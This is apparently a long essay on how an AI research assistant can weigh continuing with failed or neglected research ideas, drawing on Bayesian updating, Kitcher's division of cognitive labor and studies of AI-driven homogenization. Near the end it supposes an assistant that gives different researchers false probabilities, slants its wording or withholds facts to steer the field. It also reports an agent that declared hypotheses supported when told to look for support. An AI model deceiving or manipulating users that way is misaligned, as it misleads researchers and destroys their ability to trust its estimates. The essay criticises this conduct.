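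Measuring the rate properly would require a list of hypotheses made before the outcomes were known. Someone could take every hypothesis that a field's reviewers considered refuted in a certain year, find out which ones people kept working on, and count how many of those later succeeded. They would also need to decide what counts as success, since researchers often rescue an idea by changing it into a different one. Feyerabend and Lakatos argue from individual cases and don't supply such a count. The success rates that the assistant used for its first estimate come from first tests of new ideas, so they don't measure this rate either.

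The assistant can at least work out how likely the idea must be to justify another study. If a success would be worth 100, a second failure would be worth 1 and the study would use resources worth 6, the idea needs more than about a 5% chance of being right, or one in twenty. If the assistant can't find out how often failed ideas in alignment or a neighbouring field later prove right, it should tell the researcher that the stories of vindicated ideas show vindication is possible, but not that it is common enough to justify another study.

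### The numbers after a negative result

The assistant can update its own estimate instead. It had given the self-prediction idea a 0.10 chance of being right. Suppose the study misses a true effect 20% of the time and never gives a false positive (the numbers are still invented). A negative result is then certain if the idea is wrong and has a 0.20 chance if the idea is right:

P(right, given a negative result) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022

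So the idea's chance of being true has fallen from one in ten to about one in forty-six. The idea isn't refuted, and the researcher can truthfully say the study might have missed the effect.

Learning that the idea was wrong was worth 5 before the study. Most of that benefit has now arrived, so suppose that a second negative result would be worth only 1. With the value formula and the other numbers unchanged, an identical repeat is a poor use of effort:

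value = 0.022 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.978 × 1 − 6 ≈ 1.7 + 1.0 − 6 = −3.3

An assistant that left the value of a negative result at 5 instead of lowering it to 1 would count the same lesson twice, get about +0.6, and recommend the repeat. The calculation leaves out the money and time already spent because they are gone whether or not the researcher continues.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the first estimate. The assistant could originally have defended anything from 0.04 to 0.24, and the repeat has a negative value across that whole range:

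| Chance before the study | Chance after a negative result | Value of an identical repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.008 | −4.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | −3.3 |
| 0.24 | 0.059 | −0.3 |

Whether to continue depends much more on the quality of the first study. If that study would have missed a true effect 60% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance that the idea is true only from 0.10 to about 0.06. The researcher would also learn more from a better second study if it failed. If what they learned were worth 3 instead of 1, the second study would have a value of about 1.8. Feyerabend was right that a negative result can be the fault of the test, and this part of his case holds up best here.

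But the second study has to differ from the first. Suppose the first one missed a real effect because its measure of lying was faulty. A repeat with the same measure would probably miss it again, so the repeat's chance of detecting a true effect would be well below 0.8, and its value would be even lower than −3.3. "Try again with more training" is worth considering only if too little training is a likely reason for the failure. The accuracy of the model's self-predictions would show whether that reason is likely.

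### Agreeing on the end before the start

After a failure, the researcher can nearly always think of something to change, and the person who most wants to continue is usually the one who decides whether the change is worth trying. So the researcher and the assistant should settle the terms before the study begins. They could write down something like this, again with invented numbers:

- We will spend six weeks on the study, and at most one more week on repairs.
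- We will stop if the model predicts at least 80% of its own answers correctly but its rate of lying is less than five percentage points below that of a model with the same amount of ordinary training.
- If the model doesn't reach 80%, we haven't tested the idea properly, and we may change the training once.
- We won't change the measure of lying after seeing the results, unless we find an error that we would also have corrected if the results had been good.

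The agreement also needs to specify which repairs to the idea count as excuses. Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc repair, and each has a likely counterpart here. The first kind predicts nothing new, as when the researcher might claim that the model has become more honest in ways that no test can detect. The second makes a new prediction that nobody has confirmed. "It would work with ten times as much training" belongs here until somebody tries it. It may be true, so the researcher can list it in advance as a possible repair, with an estimate of the resources needed to test it, but can't use it afterwards to explain the failure away.

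A repair can also succeed and still be ad hoc if it has nothing to do with the programme's guiding idea. Max Planck considered his own 1900 radiation formula arbitrary, and Lakatos thought his dissatisfaction was reasonable because the formula was ad hoc in this way. If the researcher added thousands of honest answers to the training data, lying would probably decrease, but that would be a success for ordinary honesty training.

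A good repair can predict something nobody has seen, or it can explain a known fact that scientists didn't design the theory to explain. Lakatos later accepted this second kind of support, which his colleague Elie Zahar had proposed. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity got credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A revised self-prediction theory could likewise gain support from an old experiment on lying, if the researcher hadn't built the revision around that experiment.

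Fixed terms will sometimes end work on a correct idea. With the numbers above, there is a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance that the idea is right and the study misses it. Avoiding this loss would mean repeating the study after every negative result, and 98% of those repeats would test a wrong idea.

A project can also change unexpectedly, so the researcher should be able to revise the terms. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, argue that people should judge a project by how it responds to new results and adjust their support as it develops, instead of deciding its worth once. They contrast the astronomers who worked in Ptolemy's tradition with modern pseudoscientists who also put the earth at the centre. The researcher can review the terms at set points and record every change with the reason for it. Others can then check whether the researcher changed the terms because of the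 results or just to keep the project going.

Stopping can be temporary. Lakatos suggested calling a programme that has lost to a rival "shelved" rather than "eliminated", and an idea with a 0.022 chance of being right should be shelved. The researcher should write down what would justify resuming work on it. The clearest justification is new equipment. Fischer argues that particle physicists' lack of new discoveries since 2012 isn't enough to reject a more powerful collider, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue at energies that no existing machine can reach. For the self-prediction idea, a reason to resume might be a much more reliable way to tell what a model knows, or a result from another group showing that the training works in a model the researcher didn't try.

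## Allowing for how many people already work on the idea

The value formula leaves out what other researchers are doing. If six people are already testing an idea, a seventh may only find what one of the others would have found a month later, and a success then adds much less than R. So the assistant also has to estimate the researcher's marginal contribution, which is how much one more person's work would raise the chance that the field finds the answer.

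### Why a field should divide its effort

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts with an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier then reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on whichever theory was ahead, they would all have switched theories as soon as they heard the result. Anyone in charge of the whole of chemistry would have thought it a bad use of chemists to have them all working on one theory, whether before noon or after.

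Kitcher thinks a field can also benefit from divided effort when the evidence favors one side much more strongly. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher is willing to call their choice irrational as individuals, but he still thinks geology was better off than if they had given up.

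Kitcher's warning against working on a probably false theory applies to someone who ignores what others are working on. For a member of a community with a shared goal, it can be reasonable to work on the less likely theory if enough colleagues are already working on the likelier one.

For theories, Kitcher gives a condition for when a field should divide. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each theory is true, adding up to 1. Let u₁ be the value of having had everyone work on the true theory (and the loss if everyone worked on the false one), u₂ the smaller value of settling the dispute by working on both, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Dividing is better when:

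p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

At 0.51 against 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 × u₁, so dividing is easily the better choice. At 0.85 against 0.15, it is 0.70 × u₁, and dividing is better only if settling the dispute is worth nearly as much as having backed the right theory from the start. This version of the argument is therefore strong when the theories are about equally likely to be true, but rather weak when one is much less likely than the other.

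Kitcher's other version, about methods, makes a better case for long shots. Chemists want the structure of a molecule and can use either X-ray photographs or guesswork with models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them, even though the hundredth person with an X-ray machine adds almost nothing. The case for having some of them use models instead depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people to each method falls.

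### Ten researchers and two ideas

Suppose ten researchers want to know how to make models lie less. Idea A is that models lie only because of what their training rewards, so that nothing except changing the rewards will help. Idea B is the self-prediction idea. They can't both be right, and perhaps neither is. With n people working on each, the chances of success are as follows, with all the numbers invented:

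A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

The 0.6 and 0.1 are the two ideas' chances of being right. If an idea is right, each person working on it has a 30% chance of establishing that, so the chance that all n people miss it is 0.7ⁿ. Because only one idea can be right, the field's total chance of success is the sum of the chances of success on each idea. The example also assumes that success on either idea would be worth the same.

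The researchers join one at a time, and each goes where one more person adds most:

| Researcher | Would add on A | Would add on B | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1800 | 0.0300 | A |
| 2nd | 0.1260 | 0.0300 | A |
| 3rd | 0.0882 | 0.0300 | A |
| 4th | 0.0617 | 0.0300 | A |
| 5th | 0.0432 | 0.0300 | A |
| 6th | 0.0303 | 0.0300 | A |
| 7th | 0.0212 | 0.0300 | B |
| 8th | 0.0212 | 0.0210 | A |
| 9th | 0.0148 | 0.0210 | B |
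| 10th | 0.0148 | 0.0147 | A |

The seventh researcher should work on an idea one-sixth as likely to be right as A, because six people have already done most of what can be done on A. The best split, with eight researchers on A and two on the other idea, gives the field a 0.616 chance of success, compared with 0.583 if all ten work on A. The gain is modest but requires no extra people. The field would miss this gain if an assistant told all ten researchers only which idea was more likely to be right.

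The researchers don't have to get the split exactly right. A split of seven and three is worse than the best one by only about one part in ten thousand, and nine and one still gives 0.606. An even split gives 0.582, slightly worse than putting everyone on A, so dividing the work doesn't always help.

The formulas in the example are one of two kinds that Kitcher considers, which he writes as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the most that any number of people could achieve and k measures how quickly the work responds to extra people. For N researchers and two methods with the same k, the best number to put on the first is:

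n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With k at about 0.357 (so that e^(−k) is 0.7), this gives 7.5, so putting seven or eight of the ten researchers on the likelier method works almost equally well. The formula implies that once a field is large enough to divide, it should split any further researchers equally between the two methods. With twenty researchers, the best split is thirteen and seven. Kitcher treated the size of the workforce as fixed and admitted that this was unrealistic. If cheap AI agents greatly increase the amount of research a field can do, a larger share of it should go to unlikely ideas.

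The assistant's uncertainty about the self-prediction idea matters more than the exact formula. Earlier, it could defend any probability from 0.04 to 0.24 that the idea is right. The best split is nine and one at 0.04, and six and four at 0.24. Across the whole range, some of the field, but less than half, should work on the idea.

Kitcher's second kind of curve rises slowly at first, then quickly once a critical mass of people has joined, and finally levels off. If four people were enough to do everything possible on B, the first would add about 0.016 and the second about 0.034. A lone researcher who takes up a neglected idea might achieve very little, while two working together would do much better. Training runs that need shared code and a reliable measure of lying could easily follow this curve, so it would be worth asking the researcher whether anyone else would join.

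### Whether the pursuit of credit divides the work

Nobody assigns scientists to ideas in this way, so Kitcher asked whether their ambition could lead them to divide up the work themselves. Suppose that whoever makes the discovery wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful method has the same chance of winning it. The more people work on the popular method, the more attractive the unpopular one becomes, because it has fewer competitors for the prize. Under some conditions, scientists who care only about the prize divide themselves between the methods almost as well as possible, and better than scientists who care only about working on the method most likely to succeed.

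Those conditions don't hold in the ten-researcher example. If all ten work on A, each has about a 0.058 chance of winning the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 0.030 chance, so nobody moves. The field would need twenty researchers before the first one gained anything by leaving. Kitcher's result requires that the less likely method not be too unlikely and that work on it respond quickly to extra people, and the self-prediction idea meets neither condition. Kitcher found a related problem when a method needs a critical mass of researchers: a single person who switches to it may achieve too little to be rewarded. One remedy he suggests is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

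The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the argument by looking at how science gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this suits cases where a second success adds little to what society has gained from the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains that, on this argument, scientists would also spread out if they were rewarded for the expected value of their programme, whether or not it succeeded. The priority rule puts more of them on the stronger programme because they want to finish first, and Strevens thinks that division is more efficient. So the rule leaves some people on unlikely ideas, but it doesn't favour ideas for being unlikely.

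Romero objects that the first success often isn't real. In one large project, about 39% of published psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11%. Other papers had cited the studies that didn't replicate about as often as those that did. Journals award priority after reviewers have read a paper, but reviewers don't rerun the experiments. The priority rule may spread people well over new projects, but it gives them little reason to check each other's results. If somebody announced that self-prediction training reduces lying, the next researcher might contribute most by repeating the experiment, but would get very little credit for it.

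Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, also doubt that the rule divides labour well, because of how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. In a small field, a few funders can probably influence the division more than the hope of a prize does.

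Researchers may not need ambition to spread out across theories. The forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* objects that when two theories stand at 0.51 to 0.49, sensible scientists would suspend judgement and explore both. Even when one theory is well ahead, someone who wants the truth could choose the neglected one because more remains to be discovered there. Fleisher similarly argues that improving the division of labour is a reason in its own right to pursue a theory, for anyone who knows how the work is divided and wants the inquiry to succeed. This applies to a researcher who asks an assistant for advice. The assistant can tell them that the field has enough people on one theory, without appealing to their career.

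A chemist who replied to the post pointed out that the division sometimes doesn't matter, because supporters of rival theories run the same experiments to tell the theories apart. The post's author gave a counterexample from research into what killed the dinosaurs, where geologists looking for signs of volcanoes have to dig in different places from those looking for signs of a meteor. Ideas A and B fall between these two cases. A single study could train some models with changed rewards and others to predict themselves, and measure lying in all of them. If adding B to an existing study of A takes only a few days, researchers can test B without leaving A.

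### When early results mislead everyone

Kitcher's models leave out how researchers learn from one another. Zollman (2007) simulated this and found that a community is sometimes more likely to reach the truth when its members know less about each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the set-up using doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not whether the new one works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The true figure is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then use Bayes's rule to update their confidence on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and repeat the process.

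A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one, so if a run of bad luck turns everyone against the new drug, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Bad luck is common, because a drug that works 50.1% of the time will help fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches of 1,000. When every doctor sees every result, one bad run can make them all give up on the new drug at once. Doctors who sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results take longer to agree but are right more often, because some of them usually carry on with the new drug long enough to show that it is better.

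Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation under many more conditions, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that the ring's advantage depended on Zollman's choice of two almost identical drugs. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the ring's success rate was less than two percentage points higher than the fully connected group's. At 52.5% and above, there was no difference. Larger groups also gained very little from the ring. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took an average of 1,977. The ring helped most in small groups that collected little data in each round.

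A study of the self-prediction idea might well meet those conditions, with a handful of researchers, small experiments and an effect that is hard to detect. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities the model fits. They also point out that it would be odd to share less data when good data are scarce. It would be better for a few people to keep testing the less popular option, or for everyone to demand more data before dropping it. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, fully connected groups did better than rings when their members often tried the option they thought was worse.

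In all these models, a field needs some variety of opinion for a while. The assistant therefore has no reason to play down an early negative result. It can report the result in full and add that a second, better study would contribute more than usual if everyone else is about to give up because of one small study.

### Why neglect alone is not a reason

An idea is neglected when it receives little work compared with its rivals. This matters because the first few people to work on an idea usually add more than later ones. An estimate of what the next person would add already includes this advantage, so an assistant that then gives the idea extra credit for being neglected counts the advantage twice.

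Neglect is also evidence that an idea is wrong. Fleisher points out that in 1980, when nobody was working on the bacterial theory of ulcers, its neglect was a reason both to pursue it and to doubt it. Competent people who considered an idea and passed it over may have seen a problem with it. How much this should lower the estimate that the idea is true depends on why they passed it over.

Suppose first that the self-prediction idea is merely unfashionable, and that an idea is twice as likely to be unfashionable if it is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the idea is right then fall from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of about 0.053. The best split is still eight and two. If the original estimate of 0.10 already took the field's low opinion into account, the assistant shouldn't lower it again.

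Now suppose that nobody works on B because somebody ran the study from the previous section and found no effect. The chance that B is right is then about 0.022. The first person to work on it would add 0.3 × 0.022, or about 0.0065, which is less than the 0.0073 that a tenth person would add on A. All ten researchers should therefore work on A, even though nobody is working on B.

An assistant can't tell from the number of papers whether an idea is untried or has been tried without success, because researchers often don't publish their failures. It can search for earlier attempts under other names, look for a tool or dataset that the idea needs and nobody has built, and suggest that the researcher ask people likely to have tried it. If a missing tool explains the lack of published work, that is encouraging when the researcher can now build it. Telling the researcher "I found no published test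 of this, and I don't know whether anyone has tried it privately" is more useful than saying "this is neglected".

### Neglected ideas in alignment research

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, has built an alignment research programme on this argument. In December 2023 it published an agenda called the "neglected approaches" approach, arguing that researchers had explored only a small fraction of plausible ideas. The company proposed to try several that few others were working on, including some from neuroscience and psychology.

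One of these ideas, self-other overlap, has reduced lying in tests of language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their internal activity on text about others became more like their activity on text about themselves. The main test was whether a model would tell a would-be burglar which room held the more valuable object. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with seven billion parameters, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion.

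That is a good result for an idea hardly anyone else was pursuing, but a model could pass this test and still lie in the situations that most worry alignment researchers. One success also doesn't show how often neglected ideas work.

People in the field also use the argument against joining crowded areas. The DeepMind team, for example, suspected that too much effort was going into sparse autoencoders, which amounted to claiming that one more person would add more elsewhere.

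Either claim depends on knowing how many people work on each idea, and the available counts are rough. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, roughly twice as many as in 2022. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a series of volunteer reviews, lists the active research agendas and gives approximate numbers of people for many of them. These estimates can show that interpretability has many more people than some other agendas, but they are too coarse to show whether nobody or five people work on an idea as narrow as self-prediction training. In the example, that difference changes what the next person would add on B from 0.030 to about 0.005. The researcher could find out how many people work on the idea by writing to the few groups most likely to have tried it.

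## Advising many researchers without sending them all the same way

Suppose all ten researchers in the example are working on idea A, that models lie only because of what their training rewards. One of them asks the assistant whether to switch to idea B, the self-prediction idea. The right answer is yes, because one person moving to B raises the field's chance of success from 0.583 to 0.606. But the other nine may be asking the same assistant this question, and "yes" is right for each of them only if the others stay on A. If all ten hear that B is neglected and switch, nobody is left on the likelier idea and the chance of success falls to 0.097.

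| Researchers who switch to B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.582 |
| 8 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.097 |

The first two switches help, but once five people have switched, the field is no better off than before anyone switched. An assistant that answers each person separately has no count of how many have already switched.

Of course, people don't always follow advice. If each of the ten independently ends up on B with probability q, the field's average chance of success is:

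0.6 × (1 − (0.7 + 0.3q)¹⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − (1 − 0.3q)¹⁰)

When one researcher in five follows the advice (q = 0.2), the chance of success is about 0.608, close to the 0.616 of the best split. The chance falls to 0.562 when half follow it and to 0.370 when four in five do. The same advice from the assistant therefore helps the field if few researchers follow it but harms the field if most do.

Traffic forecasts have the same problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 AI agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose each day between two identical roads that slow down as they fill up. An even split would give an average trip of 60 minutes, and choosing by coin toss would give 60.8. When the agents learned which road had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. When the experimenters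 added a sentence warning that many others would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents chose the road that had been more crowded, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after a hundred rounds.

Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some habitually took the road in the tip and others habitually avoided it, which probably kept the roads balanced. The agents, by contrast, had all reasoned about what the others would do and reached the same answer. The warning also lengthened trips for two other model families, but only by about three to five minutes. The same mistake is harder to correct in research, because a driver learns about the congestion the same day, while a researcher may need a year to find out that everyone else has moved to B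 too.

### How far shared AI systems narrow research

Researchers who ask the same few models for ideas may converge even if nobody asks which idea is neglected. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ran five idea-generating systems with five language models and collected 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 for papers by human authors. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so asking several companies' models would close only about a third of the gap. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that diverse groups of AI systems could keep several hypotheses alive, as diverse groups of researchers do, but models from different companies may not be diverse enough to do this.

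The shortfall is modest, and part of it may reflect how models write rather than what they propose. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier study that treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging on the same answers. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, largely because both answers responded to the same request. The earlier study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Tang and Yang, unlike the earlier study, compared the models' ideas with human work, but a thousand human authors also vary more in style than five models.

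Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, and the agents mostly settled on one kind of method for each. Against sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Some convergence was expected, since the agents read the same literature survey and shared a forum, and it did no obvious harm. Starting five agents from five different human-written ideas did not improve their scores. But these agents could use benchmarks to find out within the hour whether a method worked, and on two of the failures they switched when another method did better. Researchers choosing between A and B don't get corrected that quickly.

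Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no narrowing in a different task. They had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Over 20 runs, OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried about three times as many analyses as either Codex or the human teams. However, the agents were given the question and could choose only how to answer it. Tang and Yang's ideas show a similar pattern, since 90% of them contained a method absent from the papers the models started from, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. An assistant's influence is therefore probably most worrying when people ask it what to work on.

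### A system that spreads suggestions out

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built DivAlign to suggest ideas that suit each researcher without giving many of them the same one. In an earlier pilot study, they asked a model for one idea for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and the titles of their papers. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates, all about estimating uncertainty in medical image analysis. The other 20 ideas were distinct.

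DivAlign works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a researcher's biography and up to 15 papers, then writes a profile covering how the work has developed, what tools and datasets the researcher has built, and which problems remain open.
2. The model uses the profile to propose five research directions.
3. The model scores each direction from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they know the literature well enough to defend it, and how much they would learn. The average is the fit score.
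4. A program chooses one of the five directions for each researcher, with a penalty for resembling what it has already chosen for others.

The program repeatedly looks at everyone who still lacks a direction and makes the choice with the highest value of:

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

For example (with invented numbers), a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66 after the similarity penalty. Another with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.70, so the researcher receives the second one. Because the penalty is small, a direction can replace the best-fitting one only if it fits almost as well.

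Xu and colleagues tried DivAlign on 95 AI researchers in five subfields. When every researcher got their best-fitting direction, its similarity to the closest direction given to anyone else averaged 0.663. With the penalty, this fell to 0.608, while the average fit score fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Using a stronger model to generate the directions made them slightly more similar.

No researcher carried out any of the suggestions, and the fit scores came from a language model that had only public information. Sixteen outside AI researchers generally preferred DivAlign's sets of suggestions to those from a simpler system, but Xu and colleagues didn't ask them to judge fit, because outsiders would find that difficult. When a stronger model rescored the same candidates, its top choice matched the original for only 29 of the 95 researchers, compared with about 19 expected by chance. Xu and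 colleagues take this as a sign that each researcher had several good options. It could also mean that the score barely separates good options from mediocre ones, in which case keeping 99.9% of it would be weak evidence that the suggestions fit.

DivAlign also doesn't estimate whether a direction is likely to be right or how many people should work on it. In the ten-researcher example, eight people should work on A, but DivAlign would penalise all of them except the first for overlapping. Because the penalty depends only on the closest match, it would be as heavy for the second person on A as for the eighth, although the second adds 0.126 to the field's chance of success and the eighth only 0.015. A better penalty would depend on how much one more person would add to that chance.

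### Four ways to divide the researchers

The simplest remedy is to vary the advice at random. If the assistant points each researcher to B with probability 0.2 and they all follow, the field gets the 0.608 calculated above. The assistant doesn't need to know who else is asking or remember other conversations, so this option protects privacy well. It does need a rough idea of the best split, but any probability from 0.1 to 0.3 gives at least 0.600. A probability of 0.5 gives only 0.562, which is worse than leaving everybody on A. In a small group, the actual split can also differ from the intended one, and with a probability of 0.2, nobody would be sent to B about one time in nine.

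Varied advice also needs varied ideas to draw on. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) got more variety by having a model list five broad directions and then dividing 150 separate requests evenly among them. Just asking for an answer that would stand out from other likely answers also helped, and used only about 10% more text. Neither method requires showing the model anyone else's answers. However, they tested both methods on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and a research idea has to be feasible as well as different.

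Random advice becomes manipulative if the assistant hides that it chose at random. After drawing B, it could easily write a persuasive case that B is the best choice for this particular researcher. It should instead say that both ideas are reasonable, that the field needs about two people in ten working on B, and that the researcher could let chance decide. The researcher can then make the random draw or ignore the suggestion.

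Matching ideas to skills gives each person a reason that applies to them. Suppose two of the ten researchers have already built tools for training models to predict themselves, and each would have a 50% chance of establishing B if it were right, instead of 30%. If those two take B and the other eight stay on A, the field's chance of success is about 0.640, which is higher than under the best split of ten identical researchers. Matching is also the least manipulative way to give different people different advice, because the assistant only has to know what each researcher can do. It can ask them, and they control how much to reveal.

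Matching ideas to researchers' skills can't guarantee that the right number of people work on each idea, however, because people in one field tend to have similar skills. In Xu and colleagues' study, detailed profiles alone did not make the suggestions more varied. With one idea per researcher, the average similarity to the closest other suggestion was 0.706 with detailed profiles and 0.704 with only biographies and titles. An assistant might also keep steering newcomers back to whatever they did first. A doctoral student may want to learn a new method, even if somebody else could use it better today.

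Central coordination can get closest to the best split. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic used a simple form of it with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, to keep the copies from pursuing nearly identical ideas. This is unobjectionable when one team runs all the agents and the agents have no careers or secrets to protect.

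Coordinating people is harder to justify. The coordinator has to know what everyone is planning, including unpublished ideas that researchers would not want competitors to learn about. Even refusing to recommend an idea could reveal that someone else is working on it. The coordinator also has to predict who will follow its advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes a hypothetical recommender that improves traffic by modelling how each self-driving vehicle would respond to each recommendation. An assistant that chose what to tell researchers by modelling their responses would be managing them rather than advising them. A funder or laboratory director can coordinate more openly, because researchers know who is dividing up the work and can object.

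The assistant can also state how crowded each idea is and leave the choice to the researcher. The multi-agent system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) similarly prompts its agents to assess whether they are merely following trends, list up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on, and give advice on how to depart from them. Telling human researchers the numbers involves little manipulation, and using published work and public project lists raises few privacy problems. The weakness is still that narrow ideas lack good counts.

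Everyone might also react to the count in the same way. The road experiment gives some hope that they won't, since people who saw the same numbers stayed close to an even split, but it gives much less hope for researchers who let AI agents choose for them. The assistant can reduce the danger by attaching a condition to its recommendation: "B is worth joining if fewer than two people are working on it, so check before you start." That is good advice however many people hear it, unless they all check on the same day, find nobody working on B, and begin. A public list where researchers announce their plans would largely prevent this.

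An assistant that talks to researchers one at a time should usually suggest ideas that match each person's skills and say how many others are already working on them. When several ideas are about equally good for the researcher, the assistant can openly suggest picking one at random. It should leave coordination to people the researchers have agreed to let coordinate them.

### What may differ from one researcher to the next

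The chance that the self-prediction idea is right doesn't depend on who is asking. If ten researchers give the assistant the same evidence, it should tell all ten that the chance is about 0.10. Someone with an unpublished pilot result may get a different figure because their evidence is different. Advice on whether to pursue the idea can reasonably differ even when the evidence is the same, since it depends on each person's skills and goals and on what everyone else is doing.

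An assistant that cared only about the field's success might break this rule by telling eight researchers that B has a 0.10 chance of being right and telling the other two 0.30. This could produce the best split without anyone noticing, but the two would go on using the false figure. Suppose they ran the study from the earlier example, which misses a true effect 20% of the time, and got a negative result. Starting from 0.30, they would calculate a 0.079 chance that the idea was right, when the correct figure is 0.022. An identical repeat would then seem to be worth about +1.2, when it is really worth −3.3. They would also discover the deception as soon as they compared estimates with a colleague, and would then have little reason to trust the assistant's next one.

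Lying would also gain very little, since openly random advice gives the field a 0.608 chance of success and the best split gives 0.616. Some researchers might refuse to move to B once they knew the reason was the good of the field, but even if half of those the assistant pointed to B refused, the chance would be 0.600, which is better than leaving everybody on A.

Giving everyone the same number is not quite enough, because the assistant could still describe it differently to different people. Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. An assistant could call a 0.10 chance "a long shot" to people it wanted to work on A and "a real possibility"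 to people it wanted to work on B. It should therefore use the same wording for the truth verdict with everyone, as well as the same number.

Withholding information from some researchers is a subtler version of the same fault. In the road experiment, trips averaged 65 minutes when only 5 of 20 agents got the warning and the rest got the previous day's travel times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 got the warning. An assistant could likewise spread researchers out by telling only some of them that an idea is neglected, but the others would then choose without a fact that matters to them. It can instead give everyone the same facts about crowding and vary only its recommendations.

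When it does vary the recommendation for the field's sake, the researcher needs to know, partly because the researcher may pay for it. At the best split, each of the eight people on A has about a 0.071 chance of succeeding first and getting the credit, and each of the two on B has about 0.026. Some people will gladly accept those odds to help the field, but a doctoral student who needs a success within a year may not. The assistant could say:

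"I think self-prediction has about a 10% chance of working, and I'd tell anyone the same. I'm suggesting it to you partly because nearly everyone whose work I could find is studying rewards, and partly because you already have the code. If you mainly want the best chance of a success of your own, the rewards project is probably better."

The researcher can now correct a mistake ("three people at my old lab are working on this") or decide to leave the field's needs to others.

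An assistant that has to disclose its reasons can't base its advice on confidential information. If it knows from another user's confidential conversation that somebody is already testing self-prediction, it can't tell the researcher, and it shouldn't quietly steer them away from the idea either. The two may then unknowingly run the same experiment. The assistant can lower that risk by suggesting to every researcher that they post a short public description of their plan before starting.

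## Telling the researcher both verdicts honestly

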